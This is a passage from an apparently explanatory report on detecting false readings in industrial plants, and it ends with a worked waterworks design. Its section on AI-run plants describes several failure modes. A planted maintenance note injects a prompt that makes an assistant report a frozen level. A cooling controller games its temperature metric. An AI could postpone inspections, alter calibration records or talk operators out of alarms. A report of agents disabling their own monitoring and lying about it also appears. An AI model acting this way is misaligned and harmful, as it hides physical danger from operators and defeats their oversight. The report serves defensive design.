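The method also works only if the attacker cannot calculate the right response. In *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems*, Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues argue for active tests because an attacker with a model of the plant and access to its data can defeat passive detection. But that attacker also threatens the active test, and Liu and colleagues cite work in which the original scheme failed against more capable adversaries. Malicious code inside the controller could see each command, including the secret part, and compute how the tank should respond. An attacker could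 also keep the live reading and add a slowly growing error to it, which would leave the response to the signal intact.

### Putting the signal at the sensor

Adding the secret signal at the sensor avoids disturbing the commands. *Distort to Detect, not Affect* (Sourav and Chen, 2022) considers an attacker who crashes a sensor and then sends readings in its name. Its method shifts each genuine reading up or down by 0.5 per cent of its range, according to a secret list of ones and zeros. On a site with a peak load of 50 kilowatts, a small controllable load could create this shift as a real change of 250 watts, so the meter would need no new software.

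When readings jump randomly across the whole range, a simple comparison of averages needs more than 80,000 samples, or almost a day at one reading a second, to bring both kinds of error below 1 per cent. Sourav and Chen use the fact that real readings usually change gradually. If the shift is ε up or down, a switch from down to up adds 2ε to the change between two readings, and a switch from up to down subtracts 2ε, so the average changes in the two cases should differ by 4ε. Their method needed fewer than 100 samples on recordings from a solar farm and from households, though part of the improvement is because these readings are easier to test than random ones.

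This scheme assumes the attacker replaces the readings completely. An attacker who instead adds 2 metres to every live tank reading would preserve the secret pattern, because the shifted-up and shifted-down readings would rise by the same amount.

### Recent work on test signals

Much of the newest research extends test signals to more kinds of plant. *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) deals with nonlinear processes, to which the formulas above do not carry over easily. *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (2026) applies them to controllers that work from camera images. *DynaMark* (2025) uses reinforcement learning (software that improves by trial and error) to manage the test signal in machine-tool controllers.

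*On the invariance of risk-sensitive LQR gain under input randomization* (2026) makes it easier to calculate how much a test signal worsens control when the controller is designed to give extra weight to bad outcomes. It still finds that a stronger signal generally makes detection easier and control worse.

*Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* (2026) proposes having equipment at the plant recover the original command before it reaches the process. This should avoid most of the disturbance, but the owner then has to trust that equipment. The test also mainly checks the link between the plant and the control station. It would not reveal a plugged port in the tank, for example, because the link would still transmit the false level correctly.

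### Identifying a sensor by its noise

Every sensor's readings fluctuate slightly, and small manufacturing differences make the fluctuations differ between devices of the same model. *NoiSense* (Ahmed, Mathur and Ochoa, 2017) tested whether these patterns could identify individual sensors, using 21 industrial instruments in two water test beds and 23 cheap ultrasonic devices.

They recorded the level sensors while the water was still, so that any fluctuation came from the sensor and not from waves. For most of the analysis, they cut the readings into two-minute pieces and calculated eight features of each, such as the spread of the values and the frequencies present. They then tested whether a machine-learning program could use these features to identify the sensor among others of its type.

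| Sensor type | Number tested | Correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial ultrasonic level sensor | 3 | 90% |
| Differential pressure transmitter | 8 | 92.5% |
| Electromagnetic flow meter | 8, in two groups of 4 | 96% and 98.2% |
| Radar level sensor | 2 | 99% |
| Cheap ultrasonic sensors | 23, in three groups | 90% to 97.65% |

The industrial level sensors kept their fingerprints over six months, even when the researchers moved them to other tanks. This is good evidence that the fingerprints exist, but the groups were small, and identifying one of two radar sensors is easier than identifying one of hundreds. The error rate is also high for an alarm. A tank that stayed still all day would yield 720 two-minute pieces of data, so a 10 per cent error rate would cause 72 false alarms a day. Requiring three failures in a row would reduce this to less than one a day if the errors were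 independent, but would delay the alarm by six minutes.

The method can catch a swapped or replaced sensor, which a check of the network might miss. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that it does not catch a replay, because the recording contains the sensor's noise along with its readings. Sourav and Chen add that a patient attacker could learn the noise pattern and reproduce it. Ahmed and colleagues also suggest running the check inside a controller, where an attacker could disable it.

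One proposed defence against replayed readings is a small transmitter on a buoy in the tank, which would occasionally send the ultrasonic sensor a false echo. The echo would be close enough to the real one not to affect control but different enough to change the noise in the readings. A replayed recording would not show this change, and an attacker watching live data would need about a minute to recognise it, which is too long to imitate it in time. To stop the attacker from predicting the false echoes, someone has to keep their timing off the plant's network.

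### Radio emissions from a controller

A processor gives off faint electromagnetic signals that depend on the instructions it is running. In *Side-channel based intrusion detection for industrial control systems* (2017), Van Aubel, Papagiannopoulos and colleagues placed a 10-millimetre wire loop over the processor of a Siemens S7-317 controller and recorded the signals with an oscilloscope. The controller ran a short program that kept a water level between two limits.

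The researchers made two small changes that an attacker might make. One reversed an instruction, so the program reported low water when the level was fine. The other raised the upper limit from 10 to 12, so the water could rise too far without a warning. They chose changes that hardly affected the program's running time, because a simple timer would catch many larger ones.

A detailed statistical profile of the signals separated the reversed instruction from the original perfectly. For the changed limit, the best result was an equal error rate of 13 per cent, meaning the detector rejected 13 per cent of genuine runs and accepted 13 per cent of altered ones. Simpler comparisons did no better than guessing. This is a problem for detecting de-calibration, which also changes stored numbers and may leave every instruction as it was. A controller repeats its program continually, so combining many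 runs could reduce the errors, provided the runs are not all misleading for the same reason.

The probe does not depend on the controller's software, so it keeps working if the controller is compromised. But someone has to record the normal profile before an attacker gets in and update it after every legitimate change. The profile also has to cover rare but legitimate actions, such as opening a breaker. Van Aubel and colleagues add that controllers of the same model differ electrically, that industrial sites have a lot of interference, and that the equipment may be too expensive for all but the most critical systems. They expect engineers to use it for occasional spot checks.

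Even a perfect result would verify only the controller's program. If someone had changed the range of the tank's transmitter, the controller would still run the intended program, but with an incorrect level reading.

### Sound, power and extra sensors

Sound and power draw come from the machinery itself. *Discussing the Feasibility of Acoustic Sensors for Side Channel-aided Industrial Intrusion Detection* (Duque Anton, Lohfink and Schotten, 2019) examined recordings from a training rig that pumped water between two containers. In one attack the pump ran dry, and in another a valve stayed open. The controller reported normal operation during both attacks, but a microphone picked up more high-frequency sound.

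The result is encouraging, but the experiment was very small. It lasted about 20 minutes and included one dry-running event and three open-valve events, so the researchers compared the sounds by hand. A noisy pumping station would be a harder test, because a passing lorry or a worn bearing could also change the sound.

Power draw is easier to interpret. The electrical power a pump needs is

P = ρgQH/η

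where ρg is the weight of a cubic metre of water, Q the flow, H the height through which the pump lifts the water and η the pump's efficiency. Lifting 6 cubic metres a minute through 10 metres at 70 per cent efficiency takes about 14 kilowatts. A clamp-on meter around the motor's cable, with its own display, would reveal a pump that was running while the screen showed it as stopped. It could not show how much water was in the tank.

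Engineers can combine several such sensors. *Defending Against the Next Stuxnet*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that Iranian researchers added sensors to a three-stage propane compressor and trained a neural network to recognise its normal behaviour. The researchers said the network detected attacks early enough to shut the compressor down. Sujeet Shenoi of the University of Tulsa objected that every machine would need its own model, that wear would make the models outdated, and that an attacker could compromise the detector too. These objections are strong for thousands of centrifuges but weaker for one large compressor, whose owner can afford a separate computer and regular retraining.

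### Why detectors are hard to deploy

Published detectors often perform much better in the laboratory than they would in a plant. In *Deployment Challenges of Industrial Intrusion Detection Systems*, Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues (2024) used data from a miniature gas pipeline to study methods that learn from labelled examples of attacks. One method caught 98.7 per cent of attacks when trained on about 48,000 attack samples, but only about 44 per cent when trained on 5,000. About three samples were enough to learn to detect an attack that used a type of network command not otherwise used, but detecting manipulated sensor readings required a great many.

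A waterworks cannot stage thousands of attacks on its own systems to collect examples for training a detector. Detectors that learn only from normal data don't need those examples, but someone still has to choose their thresholds. Researchers can tune the thresholds on data that includes attacks, while plant owners usually have no such data.

Artificial intelligence may reduce the work of writing the rules, which could make checks practical for many more controllers. SIGNAL Media's *Researchers Apply AI To Defend Against Stuxnet-Like Cyber Attacks* describes a five-year project by a US national laboratory and Georgia Tech that uses AI to turn a controller's specifications into logical rules about its behaviour over time. The rules still need genuine data, and one of the project's leaders warns that companies will not deploy the result unless it makes business sense.

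### Which methods are out-of-band

The table applies the out-of-band test to the usual form of each method, covering both the path its data takes and the path its verdict takes.

| Method | What the owner still has to trust | Out-of-band? |
|---|---|---|
| Physical prediction from SCADA data | Enough genuine readings to expose a false one | No |
| Secret signal in the commands | The secret, and the attacker's inability to compute the response | No |
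| Secret distortion at the sensor | The secret, and that nobody alters the live reading | No |
| Noise fingerprint from controller data | That nobody has recorded or imitated the noise | No |
| Electromagnetic probe | A clean profile and a separate analyser | Yes, but it checks the program and not the process |
| Microphone or clamp-on power meter | The device and its record of normal operation | Yes, if it has its own display or alarm |
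| Extra sensors with a learned model | The sensors, the model and the computer that runs it | Yes, if all of them are separate from the control system |

The methods marked "no" can still catch careless attackers and faulty instruments. Physical prediction is probably the best value among them because it needs little more than software. Its main weakness is that malicious code in the controller can choose all three readings if they come through the controller. Separate loggers that take the level and flow signals from the 4–20 mA wires, with a separate computer for the calculation, prevent this. The balance can then also expose a wrongly configured transmitter, which a logger on the level signal alone would miss.

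## What changes when AI runs the plant or reports on it

Many of the newer programs that check a plant's readings learn from data, as do some that run plants. An AI system may advise operators, summarise the plant's data for them or command equipment directly. How much harm a false reading can do depends heavily on which of these jobs the system has, and announcements about industrial AI often don't distinguish between them.

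### Where AI advises, summarises and controls

AI is most often used to give advice. *Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*, a page that the US energy laboratory NLR updated in January 2026, lists forecasting demand, finding faults and monitoring equipment among the uses of AI on power grids. According to CISA, predictive models typically run on a plant's operational systems, while large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) work mostly on business networks, sometimes with data exported from the plant.

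The electricity sector has the best public record of AI use. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025) surveys it for Idaho National Laboratory. One working deployment is at the utility Entergy Louisiana, which uses smart-meter data to predict which transformers are about to fail. According to the trade press, the system has prevented 536 outages and over 48,000 minutes of lost supply by automatically rerouting power and isolating faults. Utilities rerouted power automatically long before they used AI, so it is unclear how much of this improvement is due to AI.

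Using AI to summarise is at an earlier stage. Operators at California's main grid company, CAISO, read many free-form outage reports, often under time pressure. Stewart and colleagues describe a pilot in which an AI assistant picks out important terms, matches them with SCADA and weather data, and answers questions in ordinary language. Southern California Edison has a chatbot for the engineers who run its communications network. In July 2026 a US national laboratory and Amazon agreed to evaluate AI tools that help grid operators in emergencies, according to PNNL (2026). Larson (2026) reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that the US Energy Department is also funding tools to support operators in real time.

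Direct AI control of the grid is mostly experimental, and Stewart and colleagues write that the industry still approaches full autonomy cautiously. Sandia National Laboratories' *As data-center demand grows, Sandia advances AI controls to keep voltage steady* describes AI that adjusts grid voltage in real time. The team has tested it on real hardware in the laboratory and demonstrated it at two sites in Lubbock, Texas. Larson (2026) reports in *Microsoft's $60 Million Genesis Mission Commitment Puts Nuclear AI at the Center* that Microsoft and the Energy Department have a $60 million partnership that includes work on automating reactor control.

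Some announcements involve less AI than they seem to. *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control* (Patel, 2026) reports that engineers changed a reactor's power remotely and automatically, a first in the United States. But automatic control, such as a thermostat's, need not involve AI. Stewart and colleagues also list a commercial product for autonomous grid control, but its being on sale doesn't show that any utility has given it control.

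AI was given more control, and sooner, in cooling and chemical plants. In 2018 Google announced that AI was directly controlling the cooling in some of its data centres. Every five minutes the software chose new settings, and the local control system checked them before applying them. In 2023 the Japanese company Yokogawa announced that a chemical plant had adopted its AI to operate valves on a distillation column, after a 35-day trial the year before. Both accounts come from the companies that built the systems. In sewage treatment, vendors sell software that learns to adjust the air supply, but most of the evidence for it comes from their own case studies.

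### Four ways an AI can make a reading false

An AI can give a false reading without anyone intending it to, most simply by making an error or inventing a value. CISA warns that AI can "hallucinate", meaning produce a plausible but false answer.

In a hypothetical case, the cable from a water tank's level sensor breaks at night. The controller flags the fault, but the database stores a zero. Stewart and colleagues point out that a zero in SCADA data may mean a sensor is offline. An AI assistant that writes the morning summary might report an empty tank, and somebody would go and look. It might instead replace the zero with a likely value and report that the level stayed at 5 metres. The invented value would appear only in the summary, which has become an extra step at the end of the measurement chain.

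Language models have done poorly on a test of power-system knowledge. Behr (2025), in *Advanced AI fails test on grid knowledge*, reports that the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, quizzed leading models on what grid engineers should know. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored highest on the hardest open-ended questions. Newer models are much stronger, so the scores are a poor guide to today's error rate. The test also measured engineering knowledge, whereas summarizing a plant's data depends more on copying it accurately.

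Drift is slower. A model based on past data becomes less accurate as the plant or its surroundings change. In spring 2020, for example, lockdowns cut electricity use, and forecasting models trained on ordinary weeks predicted too much demand. Grid operators noticed quickly because they also measured actual demand.

Drift is harder to notice when the model's estimate replaces a measurement. Process plants often use "soft sensors", programs that estimate one quantity from others. Suppose one estimates the flow into the 10-metre tank from the power its pump draws. At a given power, the flow is proportional to the pump's efficiency. The model was trained when the pump was 70 per cent efficient, so at 14 kilowatts it estimates 6 cubic metres a minute. Wear then reduces the efficiency to 63 per cent. At the same power the true flow is 5.4 cubic metres a minute, but the estimate is still 6. If the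 software also calculates the level from this flow, its error grows by 1.2 centimetres a minute on a tank of 50 square metres, or 72 centimetres an hour. An operator would see the error on the next round by comparing the calculated level with a float and pointer.

An outsider can also compromise the AI. One method is prompt injection, which means putting instructions into text that the AI will read. For example, an attacker could break into a contractor's email account and send a maintenance note saying that the level sensor is under test and that summaries should give the last good value. If the assistant follows the note, it will report 5 metres every morning, even if the real level changes. The attacker has not touched a controller and may not know how the plant works.

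Attackers could feed false readings to a working model. In a hypothetical example from Stewart and colleagues, false temperature and vibration data cause a utility to miss necessary maintenance. Attackers can also corrupt the data the model learns from, and staff can do this by accident. If technicians wrongly mark some alarms as false and the model learns from their feedback, it may stop flagging real faults of that kind. Energy companies can upload their models to Mjölnir, a Department of Energy testbed, and try such attacks on them.

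The last way is to pursue a target by improving the indicator instead of the process. People have done this without AI. In 2015 it emerged that Volkswagen had sold millions of diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and turned up the pollution controls until the test ended. The cars met the limit in the laboratory but emitted many times the limit on the road.

An AI could arrive at something similar by trial and error. Suppose, again hypothetically, that software controls the cooling in a data centre and its designers tell it to minimise

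score = E + λ·max(0, T − 27)

where E is the energy used, T the temperature in °C at one sensor, and λ the penalty for each degree above 27. The score does not include the temperature anywhere else. The software may therefore find that the cheapest solution is to blow cold air at the sensor while servers at the far end of the room reach 40°C.

Every step of the measurement chain works correctly in this example. The air at the sensor is cool, so an independent thermometer beside it would give the same reading, but one at the far end would read higher. To catch this kind of failure, a gauge needs a separate path to the operator and must also measure something that the software has not learned to satisfy.

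If the software can edit calibration settings, it can bring a reading within its limit even more easily, by changing one stored number and leaving the process as it is. This is de-calibration, even though no attacker is involved.

### How this differs from Stuxnet

Stuxnet's developers had to build their malware for one plant, so they needed to know its pipes, valves and frequency converters. Langner estimates that well over half of the development cost went into hiding the attack. An AI that runs a plant may already have much of what they had to gather or build.

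| Task | Stuxnet | A plant's own AI |
|---|---|---|
| Learning how the plant works | The attackers needed detailed intelligence about Natanz | The AI may have a model of the plant and years of readings |
| Getting access | Infected computers or USB sticks carried the malware in | The owner has already granted access |
| Producing believable readings | The malware replayed 21 seconds of recorded values | The AI could calculate values that respond properly to commands |
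| Avoiding inspection rounds | Nothing in the published code suggests that it used a schedule | The AI may have the shift log and maintenance schedule |
| Explaining odd readings to staff | The malware had no way to do this | The AI may write the shift summary and answer questions |

Much of this access exists for ordinary business reasons. Stewart and colleagues recommend a "single source of truth", a common data store that combines SCADA readings, equipment records, outage histories and weather. It may also include maintenance logs. This improves forecasts and stops departments from working with conflicting figures, but it also puts the plant's readings in the same place as the records staff use to check them. CISA warns that centralizing operational data helps attackers plan more precise physical damage, so the store could save an outsider some of the research that Stuxnet required.

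An AI with access to a plant's maintenance records and schedules can affect a gauge that has no electrical connection to it. If it can edit calibration records, it can enter a false correction, which a technician may then apply to the gauge by hand. If it plans maintenance, it can put off the gauge's next inspection for a year. If it can see when inspection rounds take place, it can make risky changes between them. An attacker who controlled the AI could do all of this, and a fault in the AI or a badly chosen target could cause some of it.

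The AI's messages to operators may matter most. At Three Mile Island, the crew discounted an accurate reading because they had a ready explanation for why a pipe was hot. An AI assistant can supply such explanations whenever someone asks, for example by writing that a gauge is overdue for calibration and probably reads high.

The earlier invented example shows what this could cost. In a million occasions, 1,180 were dangerous but looked normal through the controller, and an out-of-band gauge that missed 2 per cent of dangers reduced them to about 24. Now suppose that the gauge shows the danger but operators explain it away a fraction d of the time. The share of dangers that remain hidden is

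m + (1 − m)d

where m is the gauge's miss rate. With m = 0.02 and d = 0.3, the share is 31 per cent, and about 370 dangerous occasions go unrecognised instead of 24. The gauge is as accurate as before, but it now reduces the number of hidden dangers by a factor of three instead of 50.

There is some evidence that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, misreport their actions or weaken the systems that monitor them. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and that one had falsely denied it, according to ABC News (2026) in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. This evidence all comes from computing work, not from plants. It makes the risk credible for an agent with wide permissions over a plant's software, but it does not indicate how often such an agent would hide a physical danger.

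### What nine agencies advised in December 2025

The most authoritative advice so far on AI in operational technology is the voluntary guidance that CISA and eight partner agencies published on 3 December 2025. The agencies come from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. According to NSA (2025), one of the US agencies involved, the guidance starts from the principle that owners should add AI only when its benefits clearly outweigh its risks.

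In their guidance, the agencies recommend teaching staff to check AI output against "alternative sensors", such as human senses, vibration or temperature sensors and voltage readings, and what to do if the output is wrong. This comes close to recommending out-of-band measurement, but the agencies do not say that the alternative sensor has to bypass the control system. A vibration sensor wired to the same controller would fit the wording and could give the same false picture as the AI.

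The agencies also want every process that uses AI to have a way back to ordinary automation or manual control, with set thresholds for making the switch. This protects well against an AI that fails or gives bad commands, but less well against a false reading. If someone has changed the tank's range in the controller, the ordinary program will use the same wrong level after the AI is switched off. Manual control is a weaker fallback where people rely heavily on AI, because the agencies expect them to lose the skills they need to run the plant without it.

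The agencies are firmest about language models, which they say "almost certainly" should not make safety decisions in plants. Their main reason is that the models are unreliable and sometimes hallucinate. Language models have improved a good deal since the agencies wrote this, which weakens the argument somewhat. But most have some randomness built in, so they may answer the same question differently each time, and their reasoning is hard to audit. A float switch can do the same job, and a technician can test it by raising the water level.

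For AI that changes control settings directly, the agencies recommend safety thresholds, alternative sensor readings and points where a person must step in, because problems can escalate before operators notice. They also prefer designs that send plant data out to the AI without giving it a standing connection back in. An AI that only receives data cannot change a controller, but its summaries can still mislead the people who make those changes.

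The agencies say that displays tracking the AI's performance should ideally appear within the operators' existing screens. This gives operators fewer places to look, but it makes the monitoring less independent, because anyone who can alter those screens could hide a problem with the AI along with a problem in the process.

### Idaho's tests on a real grid

INL, which developed cyber-informed engineering, has set up a programme to test AI on power equipment. Huffman (2025), in *TAIGR*, says it began with a two-day workshop for utilities, vendors, regulators and academics. Vendors were eager to sell AI tools, but many admitted they had no systematic way to evaluate the risks. With Energy Department funding, INL and its partners then started AMARANTH, a project to examine the safety and resilience of AI on the grid.

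Researchers plan to test AI-enhanced controls at full scale on the laboratory's own test grid, which can operate at up to 138 kilovolts, a voltage utilities use for long-distance lines. They are interested in believable hallucinations, plausible but wrong recommendations, and attacks that manipulate the data or the model. Andy Bochman of INL gave the example of an AI recommending an action that a human expert would know not to take.

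A physical grid has an advantage over a simulation for this work. Stewart and colleagues warn that the inaccuracies in simulated data can add up to around 10 per cent, and that simulations often leave out unusual events. On a real line, researchers can also clamp a separate meter around a cable and compare its reading with what the AI reports. Huffman describes plans and facilities but reports no results. Participation is voluntary, so vendors with weak products may stay away.

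The laboratory's later work consists mainly of questions for utilities. *Cognito Framework Workbook* (Jones, Stewart and colleagues, 2026) asks whether operators can take over without restarting the system, what safe state the system returns to when its output goes out of bounds, and how operators will know when to trust it. For the last question, the workbook suggests considering confidence indicators and explanations. These are useful against unintentional errors, but both come from the system the operator is trying to check.

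Stewart and colleagues also ranked uses of AI by how much harm an attack or failure could do. They put predicting maintenance needs in the lowest category and autonomous grid control in the highest, because false frequency data could cause part of the grid to disconnect needlessly. The ranking is their judgement, and they caution that the same use may be more or less dangerous at another utility.

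### The case that the risk is overstated

There appears to be no public report of a plant's own AI hiding a dangerous state from its operators. The accidents at Texas City and Buncefield involved dirty glass, worn parts and a missing padlock. An owner with a limited budget could reasonably fix faults like these first.

Most industrial AI has neither the access nor the ability to deceive anyone. A program that forecasts tomorrow's demand from last year's readings can be wrong, but it cannot postpone an inspection or write a false explanation. Jones and colleagues describe AI as an assistant to human judgement, and cite cross-industry figures showing that 95 per cent of organisations report little or no measurable return on their AI investments. If those figures apply to plants, AI may take over control rooms more slowly than vendors suggest.

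A stronger argument is that AI can make readings more trustworthy. Operators already miss failed sensors, and software that compares thousands of signals could find many of them. Stewart and colleagues rate the consequences of doing without AI as moderate for autonomous control but high for fault detection, because slower detection can prolong outages and increase the danger from fallen power lines.

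The formula for hidden dangers can be used to compare the gain with the added risk. If c is the chance that malware or the AI itself is hiding a danger, and m is the chance that an honest channel misses it, the share of dangers that stay hidden is c + (1 − c)m. Suppose AI halves m from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. The plant is better off as long as the AI raises c by less than about one percentage point.

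| c without AI | Hidden share without AI | Highest c at which AI still helps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| 1% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 11.8% | 10.9% |

In the first row, the AI could make concealment ten times as likely and the plant would still be better off. The halving is an assumption, and nobody has measured c for a plant with AI. The calculation also gives every hidden danger equal weight, although one that an attacker has arranged may be far more destructive than one that a worn sensor misses. Even so, the calculation is a fair argument against keeping AI out of plants altogether.

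The argument is much weaker for systems with wide permissions. *Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Electric Grid Operations* (Stolworthy, 2026), a summary of a February 2026 talk, warns that AI creates new routes to harm as it moves closer to operational decisions. New York has audited its utilities' use of AI and cited a risk in "growing dependency", according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. The absence of incidents is also less reassuring than it sounds, because few plants have given AI direct control, and a plant without independent gauges might not recognise one.

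An AI assistant's permissions can grow without anyone treating the change as a safety decision. A waterworks might buy an assistant that only reads data, then let it update maintenance records to save a clerk two hours a week. The assistant still isn't connected to the tank's gauge, but it can now change when a technician next checks that gauge.

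## Designing out-of-band measurement for AI-run infrastructure

An invented waterworks shows how an owner could protect measurements from an AI, including from its indirect influence through maintenance and staff. The AI sets the chemical doses and writes the shift reports. Constant-speed pumps send 6 cubic metres of water a minute to a town of about 30,000 people. The main limits in this example come from American water regulators.

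### Two overdoses in Massachusetts

Waterworks often add an alkali such as lye (sodium hydroxide) to make water less corrosive to pipes. In April 2007, the waterworks in Spencer, Massachusetts, added far too much. Residents complained of burns and irritated skin after showering, according to CBS News' *Lye In Water Blamed For Burns, Rashes*. WBUR's *Spencer Water OK to Drink* (2007) reported that nearly 100 people were treated.

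In June 2021, a faulty valve in the town of Oxford, also in Massachusetts, leaked eight gallons of potassium hydroxide, another alkali, into the water. Worcester Business Journal's *Aquarion Water to pay $13,500 for Oxford potassium hydroxide leak* reports that a pH probe, which measures how acidic or alkaline water is and would normally have stopped the pumping, failed to detect the leak. The company learned of the problem from a customer with a rash and "slippery" shower water, according to WaterWorld's *Mass. penalizes Aquarion Water Company for drinking water violation*. The company then measured a pH of 10 to 11, against a normal 7 to 7.5, on a scale where each unit is a tenfold change.

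These reports describe malfunctions, with no attacker and no AI. In both towns, the customers' skin gave the first warning.

### Unacceptable outcomes and time to harm

The owner first names the outcomes to prevent. *Immediate Action Levels for Water Treatment Plant Chemicals* (2011), from the Massachusetts environmental regulator (MassDEP), lists levels at which a plant should tell people not to use the water, including a pH above 11 and more than 25 milligrams of free chlorine per litre (mg/L). Too little chlorine is also dangerous, because germs survive. US federal regulations (eCFR) set a minimum of 0.2 mg/L for surface water that a plant disinfects but does not filter, and the level may not stay below that for more than four hours.

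The pH and free chlorine of the water leaving the works show these outcomes directly. The amount of lye used gives an indirect check.

The first house is 900 metres away along a main half a metre wide, so water reaches it in about 30 minutes. Someone sampling every few hours would usually discover a lye overdose only after people had showered in it. High pH therefore needs a limit that works with nobody present, while a person has enough time to find low chlorine by sampling.

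### Physical limits on the lye

Suppose the normal dose of lye is 10 mg/L, which brings the water to pH 8. At 25°C, water at pH 11 contains a thousandth of a mole of hydroxide per litre, the amount in 40 mg of lye. Real water needs a higher dose because its minerals absorb some of the lye, while cold water needs less. An engineer would find the actual dose by adding lye to a jar of the plant's water, but this example uses 40 mg/L.

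To get a permit, engineers complete MassDEP's *Water Supply Facility Checklist for Potassium Hydroxide (KOH) or Sodium Hydroxide (NaOH)* (2009), which includes a question about whether the dosing pump is too small to deliver more than 20 times the best dose. Here that would be 200 mg/L, enough to raise the pH to about 11.7. The cap makes an overdose less severe but does not prevent it.

A smaller pump can prevent it, as WaterISAC's *'15CFAM' is More than FUN with Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering (CCE)* also suggests. The pump in the example can deliver at most 30 mg/L. This limit has to come from the pump's size, not from a setting in its drive. The checklist also asks for a standby pump. Both running together would deliver 60 mg/L, so the owner fits a manual changeover switch that can power only one at a time.

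The dose also depends on the flow of water. If the flow stopped and the lye pump ran at full speed for ten minutes, it would add 1.8 kilograms of lye. In a cubic metre of standing water, that would raise the pH above 12.5, a level MassDEP associates with significant tissue damage. The State of Connecticut recommends a flow switch wired in series with the dosing pump, and does not accept a link to the water pump's motor starter as the only protection. The motor can run even when a closed valve is blocking the flow. In the example, the switch cuts power to the lye pump when the flow falls below 5 cubic metres a minute, which limits the dose to 36 mg/L.

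A small supply tank limits how long an overdose can last. Idaho's rules, reproduced by Justia, define a "day tank" as one that holds no more than 30 hours' supply, and Massachusetts asks for 30 to 60 hours. At three times the normal dose, a full 30-hour tank empties in ten hours. The Massachusetts checklist also covers whether staff fill the tank by hand. Manual filling keeps software from topping it up.

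The owner could also choose a milder chemical. On the day of the Spencer accident, the Boston area's water authority, MWRA (2007), said it uses sodium carbonate instead of lye. Raising pure water at 25°C to pH 11 takes about 600 mg/L of sodium carbonate, roughly 23 times the dose that would replace the lye here, so even the state's 2,000 per cent cap would keep the water just below that pH.

### Instruments for the waterworks

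The physical limits leave little margin, so the example system also has a pH trip with its own probes and relay. The probes sit 30 metres downstream of the dosing point. The water takes about a minute to reach them, which gives the lye time to mix. If the pH reaches 9.5, the relay cuts power to the water pumps and the lye pump, and the high-pH water stays in the main until someone flushes it out.

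Oxford's failure is a reason to fit two probes, although the reports do not describe how its probe failed. A glass pH electrode produces about 0 millivolts at pH 7 and changes by about 59 millivolts per pH unit. A short circuit therefore reads as pH 7, which looks normal, whereas a dead 4–20 mA loop is obvious because it carries no current. The relay also trips if the two probes differ by more than 0.4 pH units. The works aims for pH 8, so a probe stuck at 7 would differ from a working one by about 1 and stop the pumps.

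A small pump can't prevent an underdose of chlorine. One permitted design, according to the eCFR, shuts off the water automatically when chlorine falls below 0.2 mg/L, unless the state decides that a shut-off would endanger health or firefighting. The example has such a shut-off, with its own analyser. An operator also measures chlorine by hand, using a reagent that turns the water a deeper pink the more chlorine it contains.

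eCFR's *Analytical and monitoring requirements* provides a basis for the timing. If a works' continuous chlorine monitor fails, staff may take samples every four hours instead, for up to five working days. The example uses random gaps of two to four hours, or about eight samples a day. The thresholds come from the usual discrepancy rule, with errors of 0.1 for each pH instrument, 0.1 mg/L for the colour test and 0.05 for the chlorine analyser.

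| Quantity | Unacceptable outcome | Time to harm | Physical limit or trip | Hand reading | Threshold for action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pH | Above 11 | 30 minutes | Small pump, flow switch, trip at 9.5 | Portable meter, 8 times a day | Differs from the screen by 0.4 |
| Free chlorine, low | Below 0.2 mg/L | 4 hours | Automatic shut-off | Colour test, 8 times a day | Below 0.5 mg/L, or differs by 0.3 |
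| Free chlorine, high | Above 25 mg/L | 30 minutes | Pump too small to exceed about 7 mg/L | Same colour test | Above 4 mg/L |
| Lye used | None by itself | – | 30-hour tank | Scale on the tank, every shift | Differs from the reported use by 16% |

The last threshold follows from the size of the tank, which holds a 30-hour supply. An eight-hour shift uses 27 per cent of it. If each reading of the scale is accurate to 1 per cent of the tank, the threshold for the difference between two readings is 4.2 per cent of the tank, or about 16 per cent of what the shift should use.

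### Who reads, who records and who can stop the pumps

The operator on duty takes the hand readings and writes them in a numbered paper book before looking at the screen. This makes it harder to copy the screen's value by habit. Each page has a carbon copy. The town engineer, who does not work for the plant manager, collects the copies every week and compares them with the AI's shift reports.

If a reading passes a threshold, the operator has 15 minutes to take another with a second meter or test kit. If the second reading confirms the problem, or there is no time to take one, the operator stops the water pumps with a button wired directly to their power supply, without needing a manager's approval. The AI may also stop the pumps, but neither it nor anyone off site can restart them. Under a similar provision in the Massachusetts checklist, dosing pumps shut down by an alarm can be restarted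 only at the works.

Operators will use the button only if the town can tolerate a stop. In their battery and microgrid example, Lampe and colleagues state the worst consequence of an attack that the owner would accept. For the town, that is a few hours without new water. Its reservoir holds 4,000 cubic metres, enough for 11 hours, but an AI told to save energy might let the reservoir run low, and any stop would then soon leave people without water. The reservoir therefore needs its own float and pointer, and a minimum level that the AI cannot change.

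### How the AI could still undermine the checks

Nothing on the AI's network can alter the flow switch or the colour test. But the AI also plans maintenance, orders supplies and writes instructions, and it could accidentally weaken the checks through any of these.

**Calibration.** An AI rewarded for cutting labour costs might keep postponing the calibration of the pH probes. The remedy is to tag each probe with an expiry date and require the works to stop when that date passes. The Massachusetts checklist calls for a test of all pH alarms and controls every quarter. The best way to do this is to dip a probe into a solution of known pH, say 10, and see whether the water pumps stop. The AI could still cause the test to be rushed by filling the technician's day with other jobs.

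The AI might order lye at 50 per cent strength because it is cheaper to ship than the usual 25 per cent. A litre of the stronger solution contains about 2.4 times as much lye, so the most the pump could physically dose would rise from 30 to 72 mg/L. The pH trip should still act, but the pump would no longer be a safeguard. A person should check each delivery with a hydrometer, a glass float that sinks less deeply in a denser liquid. The usual solution is about 1.27 times as dense as water and the stronger one 1.53. The same person should compare spare parts with a printed list to catch a larger pump or a meter with a radio, though a part with a hidden fault could still get through.

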